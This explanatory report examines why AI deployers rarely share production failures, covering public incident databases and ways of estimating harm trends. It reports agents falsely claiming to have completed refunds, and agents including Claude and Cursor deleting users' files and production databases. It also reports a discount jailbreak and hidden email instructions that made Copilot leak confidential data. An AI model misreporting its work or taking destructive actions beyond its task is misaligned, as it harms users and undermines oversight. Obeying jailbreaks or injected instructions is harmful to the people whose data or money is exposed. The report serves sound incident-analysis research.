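# Why deployers rarely share what they learn about AI failures in production

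## What deployers learn once an AI system is in use

Organisations now use AI systems to answer customers, read medical scans, screen payments and drive cars. Developers test these systems before release, but some failures appear only in production, once the systems are in real use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues from the US standards agency NIST, gives several reasons. Most tests take place under controlled conditions, the same input can produce different outputs, and no test covers everything users will try. So the organisation that runs a system gradually learns things about it that the developer did not know at launch.

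What deployers learn about failures could help others avoid the same problems, but they seldom share it widely. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues listed an "immature information sharing ecosystem" among the gaps in the field. One workshop participant asked how companies could share incidents "across the industry to collectively improve".

### Providers and deployers

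The EU AI Act calls the two main parties providers and deployers. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that buys scan-reading software is a deployer, and so is a bank that licenses a fraud detector.

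An AI company that runs its own public chatbot is both provider and deployer, because the Act counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service. The best-documented production failures come from such companies. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services, partly because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. But Microsoft also has engineers who can inspect the service from the inside and change it. A bank that rents the service doesn't have that access and usually doesn't have such engineers, so the 38.3% figure can't be used to estimate what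 a bank or a hospital would notice.

### One assistant, three failures

Imagine a furniture retailer that buys a customer-service assistant from a software company. The assistant answers questions about orders, offers small discounts and issues refunds. The retailer is the deployer and the software company is the provider, although the software company did not build everything itself: it rents the underlying language model from a large AI developer. (The Act calls a company in this position a "downstream provider".)

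The retailer has four ways of finding out how the assistant is doing: logs, customers' complaints, corrections by staff who take over a conversation, and eventual outcomes such as the state of the accounts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. It describes a full log as containing the standing instructions, the user's messages, any outside information the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, all with timestamps. The retailer may hold only part of this log and the provider the rest.

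Deployers rely heavily on people to evaluate their AI systems. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined a survey with 20 case studies, 74% of the respondents who described their evaluation methods had humans check the outputs. Three-quarters of the case-study teams had no standard set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions.

**Drift** is a change in the data or the world that makes a model less accurate than it was when tested. In March, for example, the retailer cuts its return period from 60 days to 30 and updates the assistant's instructions. The assistant still sometimes tells customers 60, because the provider had tuned it on two years of conversations in which 60 was the right answer.

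The retailer learns of the error from staff who keep correcting the date and from customers who try to return a sofa on day 45. To find out how often it happens, someone has to check conversations against the new policy by hand, because Rao and colleagues report that correct answers for live cases often come late, cost a lot or do not exist. The provider may be able to read the same conversations, but it would notice nothing wrong because nobody told it about the new policy. Other retailers see none of this, and a consumer regulator or the public might hear from one angry customer.

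In May a customer finds wording that makes the assistant issue a discount far above its limit. This is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The wording spreads on a bargain-hunters' forum, and the retailer sees a jump in large discounts and finds the exact text in its logs.

In this case, the provider may have a better view than the shops. If its contracts let it inspect traffic from several shops, it can spot the same wording at each of them. The shops don't warn one another, though they may all be open to the same trick. A regulator has no particular reason to look. The public sees screenshots, which show that the trick worked but not the instructions and filters that failed to stop it.

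In 2025 researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data. They told Microsoft, which fixed the fault. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public notices described what happened but omitted the details that would show how and why the assistant followed the instructions.

A silent failure triggers no alarm, so the system appears to be working. For example, some customers pay partly by gift card, and for those orders the retailer's order system passes the assistant only the amount charged to the bank card. A customer who returns an $80 lamp, $12 of it paid by gift card, gets only $68 back, yet every step is reported as successful. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes the same pattern in the connections between agents and other software, where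 a reply is well formed and carries no error code but contains the wrong number.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent falsely claimed to have completed a task, such as issuing a refund that the database had no record of. Such false claims accounted for 45% of the failed airline conversations and 47% of the failed retail ones, but only 3% of the failures in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Because these are shares of failures in a test where most conversations succeeded, they don't show how often false claims occur in any real business. The difference does suggest that the share depends heavily on whether the customer can check the result.

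In the furniture retailer's case few customers do. The dashboard shows refunds completed and conversations closed. An accountant finds the shortfall at the end of the quarter, while reconciling the gift-card balances. *Measuring Agents in Production* describes a similar delay at a team whose agent handles insurance approvals. The team got feedback only through later consequences such as financial losses. By the time the retailer's accountant notices the problem, part of the record may be gone. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. The provider has a list of successful refunds but no access to the accounts, and peers, regulators and the public have no information.

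No one in this example has all the information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides post-release information into data on where a model is in use, how people use the applications built on it, and what impacts and incidents occur. The model's developer is best placed to collect the first kind. The software company and the retailer each have part of the usage data, and the retailer and its customers experience the impacts.

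### Incident, near miss, flaw and complaint

People use these four words loosely, and a good deal turns on the differences.

*Name it to tame it*, an article from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The loss of $12 by the customer counts as an incident if "property" is read generously. It falls far short of the AI Act's narrower "serious incident", which requires serious harm to property.

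A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a clerk had spotted the $68 before the money went out, that would have been a near miss. The OECD has a broader term, "AI hazard", for events and circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the public AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events, while the AI Act's definition leaves them out.

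A flaw is a condition in the system, here the order system's tendency to pass on the wrong amount. It exists even if nobody has lost money because of it yet. A complaint is a person's account of something that went wrong for them. It may be mistaken, but it may also be the only sign of a flaw.

The counts can differ widely. That one flaw might produce 400 short refunds and six complaints, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether the 400 refunds are one incident or 400. The reporting channels differ too. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes incident databases from flaw-disclosure schemes, such as the bounties that companies pay to people who find bugs. It proposes a further channel that would gather many individuals' reports about one system to evaluate it.

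Near misses are the easiest of the four to lose, because no one outside the deployer has a reason to complain. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other physical systems, recommends recording near misses and human corrections, since both can reveal a weakness before it does serious harm. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

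### Four recipients

A deployer can share what it learns with its provider, its peers, an authority or the public, and it may be willing to tell one but not another. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats several features of a reporting system as separate design choices, including who submits a report, who receives it, whether harm has already occurred and whether the reporter stays anonymous.

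The furniture retailer will probably report the jailbreak to its provider that same afternoon, because it wants a fix. The provider needs the report because, according to earlier research that Rao and colleagues quote, developers learn how people use their models only when a deployer monitors that use, or hears from its own customers, and passes on what it learns. The retailer may never tell a rival shop. It will tell an authority if the law requires it to, or if it trusts the authority to keep the report confidential, and such a report need not reach anyone else. The retailer may prefer that customers never hear that the assistant could be talked into a discount.

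Deployers can also publish only part of what they learn. Chen and colleagues published detailed percentages but withheld the number of incidents, citing company policy. By contrast, in *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) released all 22 full postmortems (written accounts of a failure, its causes and the repairs) from eight weeks of running a personal-assistant system. Wu is an independent researcher, and the system had no paying customers to lose.

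### Depth and breadth

A deployer's own records can show in detail which message came before a failure, what the software did next, how long the fault lasted and who noticed it. Wu argues that such details survive only where someone runs one system continuously and writes up each failure in full. One deployer's records can't show patterns that appear only across many organisations. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes developers and deployers as holding detailed but separate logs, while academic and non-profit collections are broader but rely on public information that is biased and thin. The lead author works for an AI insurance company, which would have a use for pooled data, but the description fits the other evidence.

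Deployers could detect rare failures by pooling their records. Suppose a fault occurs once in 50,000 conversations and a retailer handles 10,000 a month. The retailer will see the fault about once every five months and will reasonably attribute it to chance. Twenty such retailers using the same assistant would together see about four cases a month, enough for someone to start looking for a cause.

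It could also turn counts into rates if deployers reported how much they use the system. A shop with 30 wrong refunds in 60,000 conversations has an error rate of 0.05%, while a shop with only 10 in 2,000 has a rate of 0.5%, which is ten times higher. A shop that reports no errors may have a reliable system, but it may also have very few customers or not be checking for errors.

Pooled reports of failures could also warn other deployers. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single flaw or jailbreak can reach many deployers at once. They note that this danger is limited because providers run several families of models and many application developers keep a backup from another supplier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that combining reports from developers and users would narrow the gap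 between what regulators and industry know, and would allow both to coordinate their response.

Some lessons are more useful to other deployers than others. Knowing about the jailbreak would help any shop whose assistant runs on the same model, and knowing about the gift-card fault would help any shop with the same order software. The confusion over return periods is mostly specific to this retailer, though rechecking an assistant after every policy change would be useful elsewhere too.

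None of this can happen unless deployers hand something over. The candidate reasons why they mostly do not are these:

- Nobody noticed the failure, or nobody wrote it down.
- A written account could become evidence against the deployer in court.
- News of a failure could put off customers and investors.
- Sharing could help competitors or breach a confidence, while most of the benefit went to others.

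## What public AI incident databases record and what they miss

The public record of AI failures has large gaps. A failure may be missing because the deployer kept it secret, because nobody noticed it, or because no journalist thought it worth a story. How much readers can infer about deployers from these gaps depends on how people compile the record.

Four collections hold much of the public record of AI incidents and weaknesses. The AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor list events, mainly from news reports. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) lists weaknesses in AI systems.

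### How the collections work

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, modeling it on aviation accident records. Anyone can submit a report through a web form. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues found that most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts (*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, though a few run keyword searches. A human editor then decides whether the event involves an AI system and an alleged harm or near harm. If it does, the editor opens a new incident or adds the report to an existing one. The database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them when Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded it in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026)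 lists 1618 as the latest incident number at the end of July 2026.

Editors often struggle to decide what counts as one incident. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that nobody can say exactly when the harm began or ended, and that an editor could file one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family. They call a repeated failure a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known incident. An editor could treat the furniture retailer's 400 short refunds as one incident with 399 variants.

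Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, but a few people submit most of the reports. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions in total. The 123 contributors who gave their names sent in 4,932 of these, and the other 934 were anonymous. A leaderboard on the database's *About* page credits 3,336 reports, about 57% of that total, to Daniel Atherton, the lead editor. The next named contributor, a former data editor, has 417. Agarwal and Nene (2025) report in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that Atherton had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. The leaderboard now lists 902 for him, so he submitted most of the incidents added since then. The named submitters in the top seven in 2024 were individual editors and researchers, plus AIAAIC, with 25 incidents. None was a company reporting its own failure.

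AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from anyone, and reviewers check them before publication. Its scope is wider than the AIID's. For example, one entry is about Adobe training its Firefly image generator on competitors' images, which may not count as an incident under other definitions. Agarwal and Nene counted 905 entries in May 2024, 47% of them about the United States alone. The published spreadsheet leaves out contributors' details, so outsiders can't tell who submits. It has columns for country and sector, which the AIID lacked, while the AIID named the harmed parties. Only six fields matched between the two databases, which makes them hard to combine.

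The OECD's monitor, known as AIM, builds each entry from a cluster of news articles, though the organisation is developing a way to accept submissions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the steps. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news, first from a summary and then from the individual articles. Another model writes the title, summary and tags, and compares each event with the ten most similar ones on file to catch duplicates. Articles that appear more than four days after the event are likely to end up in a separate entry.

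The automated method produces far more entries. The OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, up from about 18,935 around 10 November. That is nearly 30 more a day, while the AIID added 148 incidents in three months. Many of the monitor's entries contain nothing a deployer could learn from. On 4 December it added two separate hazards about the same fall in Bitcoin's price, set off by investors' fears of AI code-breaking. The next day it added one about a speech in which the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned of catastrophic AI risks. Hazards made up more than a third of the total when Mengesha and colleagues counted.

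AVID records flaws rather than individual incidents. Agarwal and Nene describe it as an open-source catalogue of the ways models, datasets and systems can fail, with details of how to test for each weakness and reduce it. It draws on the example of CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known software security flaw a single identifier. Like the other databases, it depends on information that is already public or that someone volunteers. In the gift-card case, an AVID entry would describe the flaw in the order system, not the short refunds. One entry can stand for thousands of failures or none, so AVID's size can't be compared with that of the other three.

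### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six filters. The table applies these filters to the retailer's short refunds. The percentages are invented to show the arithmetic, and each applies only to the cases that passed the previous filter.

| Filter | What has to happen to a short refund | Invented chance | Left from 10,000 |
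|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices that money is missing | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | They trace it to the AI assistant and not to a clerk's mistake | 50% | 2,500 |
| Recording | Somebody writes it down, and the record survives | 60% | 1,500 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 10% | 150 |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | 30% | 45 |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 80% | 36 |

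None of these chances is tiny, yet only 0.36% of the harms become entries. For a robotaxi that hits a pedestrian, the six chances might be 99%, 95%, 98%, 90%, 90% and 100%. About 75% of such crashes would then reach the database, roughly 200 times the share for short refunds. The database would hold about 36 entries from 48 crashes and about 36 from 10,000 short refunds, so a reader could easily conclude that the two problems were equally common.

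Mengesha and colleagues expect real databases to have the same bias. They think sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers with the means to complain are the most likely to be recorded. As an example of a harm unlikely to be recorded, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the problem.

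The databases' contents are consistent with this. Richards and colleagues found that 35% of AIID incidents involved one of 16 big technology companies as developer or deployer. News editors' preference for familiar names could explain this, but so could the companies' enormous numbers of users. Banking and financial services accounted for only 40 of AIAAIC's 905 entries in 2024. Banks' systems may rarely fail, or their failures may rarely make the news.

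A deployer's willingness to talk matters mainly at the fourth filter. The first three can remove a failure before anyone has something to share, so a missing entry is weak evidence that a company is hiding anything. But disclosure has the most room for improvement in the invented example. Raising it from 10% to 50% would increase the number of entries from 36 to 180, while widening the database's definition to admit every captured report would increase it only to 45.

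### Why a rising count need not mean rising danger

News reports often treat these counts as a measure of how dangerous AI is becoming. Booth (2026), writing in TIME about AI's growing potential for harm, cited AIID figures. Incident reports had risen by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. But a count of entries is the product of three things:

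recorded count = exposure × harm per use × chance of being recorded

Exposure means the amount of use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people have 10 million conversations with an assistant in a year, one in 10,000 causes harm, and 1% of the harms reach a database. That makes 1,000 harms and 10 entries. The next year there are 30 million conversations and only one in 20,000 causes harm, but journalists are more interested, so 2% of the harms reach the database. That makes 1,500 harms and 30 entries. The number of entries has tripled, while total harm has risen by 50% and the risk per conversation has halved.

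The chance that an incident is recorded changes in practice. The AIID gained 109 incidents between February and April 2026, and Atherton explained that much of the work had gone into finding cases the database had previously missed, especially in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe, including fake medical adverts from 2024. A plot of new entries by quarter would show these older cases as growth in 2026.

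On its *AI Incidents* page, the OECD refers to an exponential increase in incidents but acknowledges that media and academic reports probably cover only a small subset of them. On the front page of its incident monitor, it says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend measures danger, because the first has no denominator and the second is relative to the amount of news about AI, which may not follow the amount of use.

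### Estimating harm and exposure separately

As a remedy, Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a narrow question that specifies a subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe (SORT). The furniture retailer might ask how many refund conversations (subject) with customers who had paid partly by gift card (opportunity) ended in a refund that was too small (risk event) each quarter (timeframe). Two analysts who agree on this question will at least be counting the same thing.

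The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two successive periods, using the best evidence available. A few fields have direct measurements, such as official crash filings. More often the analyst has to combine partial sources or ask experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. Mengesha and colleagues regard abstention as a finding because it identifies a harm that nobody has adequate data on.

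If the evidence is good enough, the two trends together give one of four categories:

- Escalating: harm per use is rising, and exposure is steady or rising.
- Mitigating: exposure is rising, but harm per use is not.
- Concentrating: exposure is falling, but harm per use is not.
- Receding: harm per use is falling, and exposure is steady or falling.

Trends are easier to estimate than totals from a source that misses most harms, because the year-to-year comparison is accurate as long as the source catches the same share each year. If it catches 1% of harms one year and 2% the next, the comparison is off by a factor of two. This is a real concern for anyone who relies on the AIID alone, because its intake depends heavily on where its lead editor has been looking.

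In their main example, the researchers asked how many conversations in 2024 and 2025 involved a US user seeking support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The databases were little help. A language model searching the AIID found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because some entries covered company statements or whole studies, the estimated number of harms behind them rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

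The researchers had to build the estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published figures on how well successive models responded in such conversations. The researchers used these figures to infer a failure rate of about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They combined this with estimates of US user numbers and assumed that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users.

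| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Harm grew more slowly than use, so the category is "mitigating". When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, "mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

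The direction of the trend is more credible than the totals, because OpenAI's failure rates came from challenging conversations and applying them to every relevant conversation probably overstates the harm. The millions of bad responses in the estimate also can't be compared with the handful of cases in the databases, because a bad response is not the same as an injury. The estimate depends on statistics that one provider chose to publish. By May 2026, Google had released no equivalent figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. The researchers could not estimate AI-aided cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attempts go unreported.

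### What a useful record would contain

Even a good estimate of harm per use doesn't explain why a system failed. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an AI agent's failure into three groups. System factors include the agent's training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information the agent had. "Cognitive errors" are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the researchers don't claim that agents think as people do. To choose between these explanations, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system (and sometimes access to it), and details of the tools.

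A typical public entry has very little of this information. In November 2026, the OECD's monitor added an incident involving William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Anthropic's assistant Claude deleted a year's worth of Baude's lecture notes and a syllabus during a routine editing task, though the files could be recovered. The entry has tags for the industry (education) and the type of harm (economic or property). Because Baude was using Claude for work, he or the university would be the deployer under the AI Act, and Anthropic would be the provider. The table compares the entry with the main items on Ezell and colleagues' list.

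| What an investigator needs | What the entry contains | Who could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Routine editing task" | Baude, or Anthropic's logs |
| The agent's standing instructions | Nothing | Anthropic |
| The agent's written reasoning and the command that deleted the files | Nothing | Anthropic or Baude, if either still has the log |
| The exact model version and its settings | "Claude" | Anthropic |
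| Recent changes to the model or its software | Nothing | Anthropic |
| The tools the agent could use, and its permissions | A general remark about broad file access | Baude and Anthropic |
| The state of the files before and after, and any error messages | The files vanished and were recoverable | Baude's computer |

Without these details, nobody can tell which lesson to draw. If the request was ambiguous, users need better advice. If the software let Claude delete files without asking, Anthropic could add a confirmation step. If a recent update caused the behaviour, other customers should have been warned that day.

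The public collections do cover incidents across companies. In a single quarter of 2026, the AIID added reports that a Claude Code agent had deleted a company's production infrastructure, that Google's Antigravity had wiped a user's drive, that Claude Cowork had removed 15 years of family photos, and that a Cursor agent had deleted a firm's production database. No single deployer's logs would have shown that products from three companies had the same kind of accident. But the reports don't establish whether the accidents had a common cause. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with car crashes. One crash may follow unexpected braking and another a misread stop sign, but press reports often lack the details needed to tell them apart.

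The AIID has a scheme for classifying technical causes. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents, marking each cause as known or potential because the public reports were incomplete. The classifications can be coarse. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, annotators attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", which leaves open whether, for instance, the people who rated its answers during training had received poor instructions.

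Logs can contain personal data and trade secrets, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report include redacted logs, the exact version of the system and basic facts about its tools. Companies would keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. Paeth and colleagues warn that some gaps would remain even if reporting were compulsory, because a deployer may never have logged the relevant part of the system or may have lost the data.

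### What the databases have achieved

The databases have so far been more useful to policymakers, journalists and teachers than to engineers. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor writes that the OECD based its common reporting framework partly on the AIID's work, and that the framework led to work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO. The Guardian used the database's analysis to report that deepfake fraud had reached an "industrial scale". Richards and colleagues mention an undergraduate machine-learning course that taught with the AIID and improved students' understanding of AI harms.

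Richards and colleagues are more doubtful about its original purpose, which was to help developers avoid one another's mistakes. The best example they found of broad technical learning from public reports was a study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Its author could identify 24 sources of risk only because official investigators had published their findings on the crash, and most AI incidents have no such investigation.

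The AIID's editors have tried to get the missing details from the companies. Since 2023 they have tagged official responses from developers and deployers, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 reports with this tag, which covered 48 incidents, and found that 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response. Most were reactions from victims and lawmakers, or quotes that journalists had obtained. Only five were official statements volunteered by a company. These included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and a report from a security-robot company whose machine had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn and improve, but did not explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

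McGregor had meant the AIID to be one of many linked collections, with companies and governments gathering and sharing their own incident data. In June 2026 McGregor wrote that this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped" and blamed the companies' silence mainly on their fear of being sued.

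## Failures that go unnoticed or unwritten

A deployer may never notice a failure, in which case fear of lawsuits can't explain its silence. It may also fix a failure without writing anything down, or keep a record that nobody outside the company could follow. In all three cases it has nothing useful to share, even if it has no legal or competitive reason to stay silent.

At the furniture retailer, nobody knows about the short refunds until the accountant reconciles the gift-card balances. Staff do notice that the assistant gives the wrong return period, but they correct the date and move on without recording the error. When an engineer fixes the refunds, the ticket might read "order svc sends net of GC, patched in adapter". A few colleagues would understand that, but another shop would learn nothing from it.

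### Tacit knowledge and sticky information

Tacit knowledge is what people know from practice but have not written down, and may be unable to write down fully. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how.

In a 1994 article, Eric von Hippel, an economist who studies innovation, called information "sticky" if it is expensive to transfer to someone else in a form they can use. Tacit knowledge is sticky because the other person may have to learn it by working alongside an expert. Written information can be sticky too. If the retailer handed over 100,000 conversation logs, another shop would still have to learn how the retailer's order system works before it could find the gift-card fault in the logs.

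Giving engineers time and money to write reports should help if the only obstacle is that writing takes too much work, but it will achieve little if they can't put what they know into words.

### When nobody notices

Ordinary software monitoring checks whether a system is running and how fast it responds, so a wrong answer that arrives promptly passes. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess the quality of a language model's output in production beyond such basic measures. This is a general judgement rather than a survey result, but surveys suggest the same.

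*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work on such systems, two-thirds of them in teams of ten or fewer. Seventy per cent had run into problems in production, and the rest may not have looked for any. The paper cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, in which most production models had no monitoring. People who did monitor their systems complained that the tools were hard to set up, added to their workload and produced too many alerts.

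Having people check the output helps, but they miss many failures. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared ways of judging whether a business agent had completed its tasks. For one agent, human reviewers were right 67.9% of the time, an AI judge 75.6%, and the two together 82.1%. Most of the reviewers' mistakes were marking incomplete tasks as completed, and nearly half the tasks they marked as completed were not. Without confidence intervals, the ranking of the three methods is uncertain. Still, a deployer that relies on human checks, as most do, could be counting many failures as successes.

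### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wu's study follows silent failures from start to finish in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as compiling an evening digest, and sends the results to its owner through WhatsApp and Discord. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, but between 9 April and 2 June 2026 Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

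| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or operating system | 1 | Invalid text characters killed a monitoring script, which stayed dead for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, missed it in all of them and ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | Because of a wrongly named field, 67 checks ran no code at all and passed for months |
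| Fabrication by the language model | 4 | A digest announced the release of a software version that existed only in internal notes |
| Missed steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because the operating system blocked access |

The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days. The 60-day failure lasted so long partly because the operating system also blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate it. The tools returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded this as normal.

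Wu considers fabrication the most dangerous class and calls it "fail-plausible": the system turns an internal error into fluent, fitting and false output. The main example is a report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models.) It came about in five steps:

1. A malformed character in some text from the web cut short a request to a language model.
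2. The software rejected the request with an error message, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote the message to the same channel as the data, so it ended up among the notes that the assistant was due to analyse.
4. A second request asked a language model to find common themes in those notes. The model found a lot of error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face.
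5. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

The owner received a well-written article and had no obvious reason to doubt it. After a crash, the missing digest would at least have been a clue. Wu's most important repair was a tiny change that redirected the error messages to a separate channel.

A person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, often from a vague clue such as a digest that looked shallow. Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would, with no coding allowed, and reports that this still finds more than the automatic checks do. Tests caught almost none of the silent failures, which is less surprising, because any failure they caught early never became silent and so never entered the study.

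Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the system's automatic audit could have prevented them. It could not have fully prevented any, though it might have given a partial warning of two. The audit missed 12 of the failures because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu added new checks after each incident and judged that they would at least partly block the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

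If checks mainly stop failures that someone has already seen, sharing could help deployers by telling them about failures that others have seen. Wu added a check for the platform crisis only after suffering it, but a deployer who reads Wu's account could add one beforehand.

The study covers one system on one computer, with one human operator and an AI assistant, Anthropic's Claude. The operator and Claude classified the incidents without independent coders, and Claude also helped write the postmortems and drafted the paper. Wu may be an unusually attentive reader, which would raise the 70% figure. The sample leaves out any failure still undetected when the study ended, so the true maximum may be longer than 60 days. Wu expects the mechanisms, but not the percentages, to hold elsewhere.

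### Why engineers write so little down

For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers during the 2021–22 academic year, before ChatGPT was released. Seven of them complained about undocumented knowledge. At one company, the developer who knew most about a system had left, and nobody dared to touch some parts of it. Another engineer said the team learned faster than it could document, and that notes tended to "disappear to the ether" even when someone wrote them.

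Some of this knowledge seems to be tacit. One company paired new engineers with an experienced colleague when they first went on call, because the newcomers could not yet tell which alerts mattered. An engineer elsewhere estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. People learn to recognise the other 10% by watching. Another engineer said they had "sort of poked around" until they found a bug, which would be hard to turn into instructions.

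But engineers do write when it is part of the job. Six of the 18 described on-call rotations in which the engineer on duty wrote up the main problems and repairs at the end of each shift. Four of those six were also among the seven who complained about undocumented knowledge, so the reports clearly left things out. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the study, described engineers as relying heavily on conversation, with Slack messages and tickets as a supplement. Engineers can therefore put what they know into words, but the explanations they give each other in conversation don't get documented.

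Today's teams have somewhat different problems. Several engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study didn't worry much about slow drift because they retrained their models often, in one case every day. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that 70% of deployed agents ran on off-the-shelf models whose weights the team had not tuned. Such a team depends more on its provider, and a model upgrade can itself cause failures. One team kept running older models because switching to newer ones would have broken its agent's workflow.

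That lesson would be useful to many other deployers, and it came out in an interview of 30 to 90 minutes. The researchers promised anonymity and asked good questions, and engineers told them things that their companies normally keep private. So at least some unpublished knowledge is easy to express. But interviews are a biased test of this, because they can only collect what people can put into words. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), which used focus groups, acknowledges that it may underrepresent tacit and improvised practices for this reason.

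Failing to write lessons down also hurts the company itself. Wu once added a missing line of code to one script without recording a general lesson. Two days later, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. Every failure that recurred in Wu's study had been repaired without a written rule or an automatic check to prevent it. No failure recurred once Wu had turned the lesson into a written rule and then into an automatic check.

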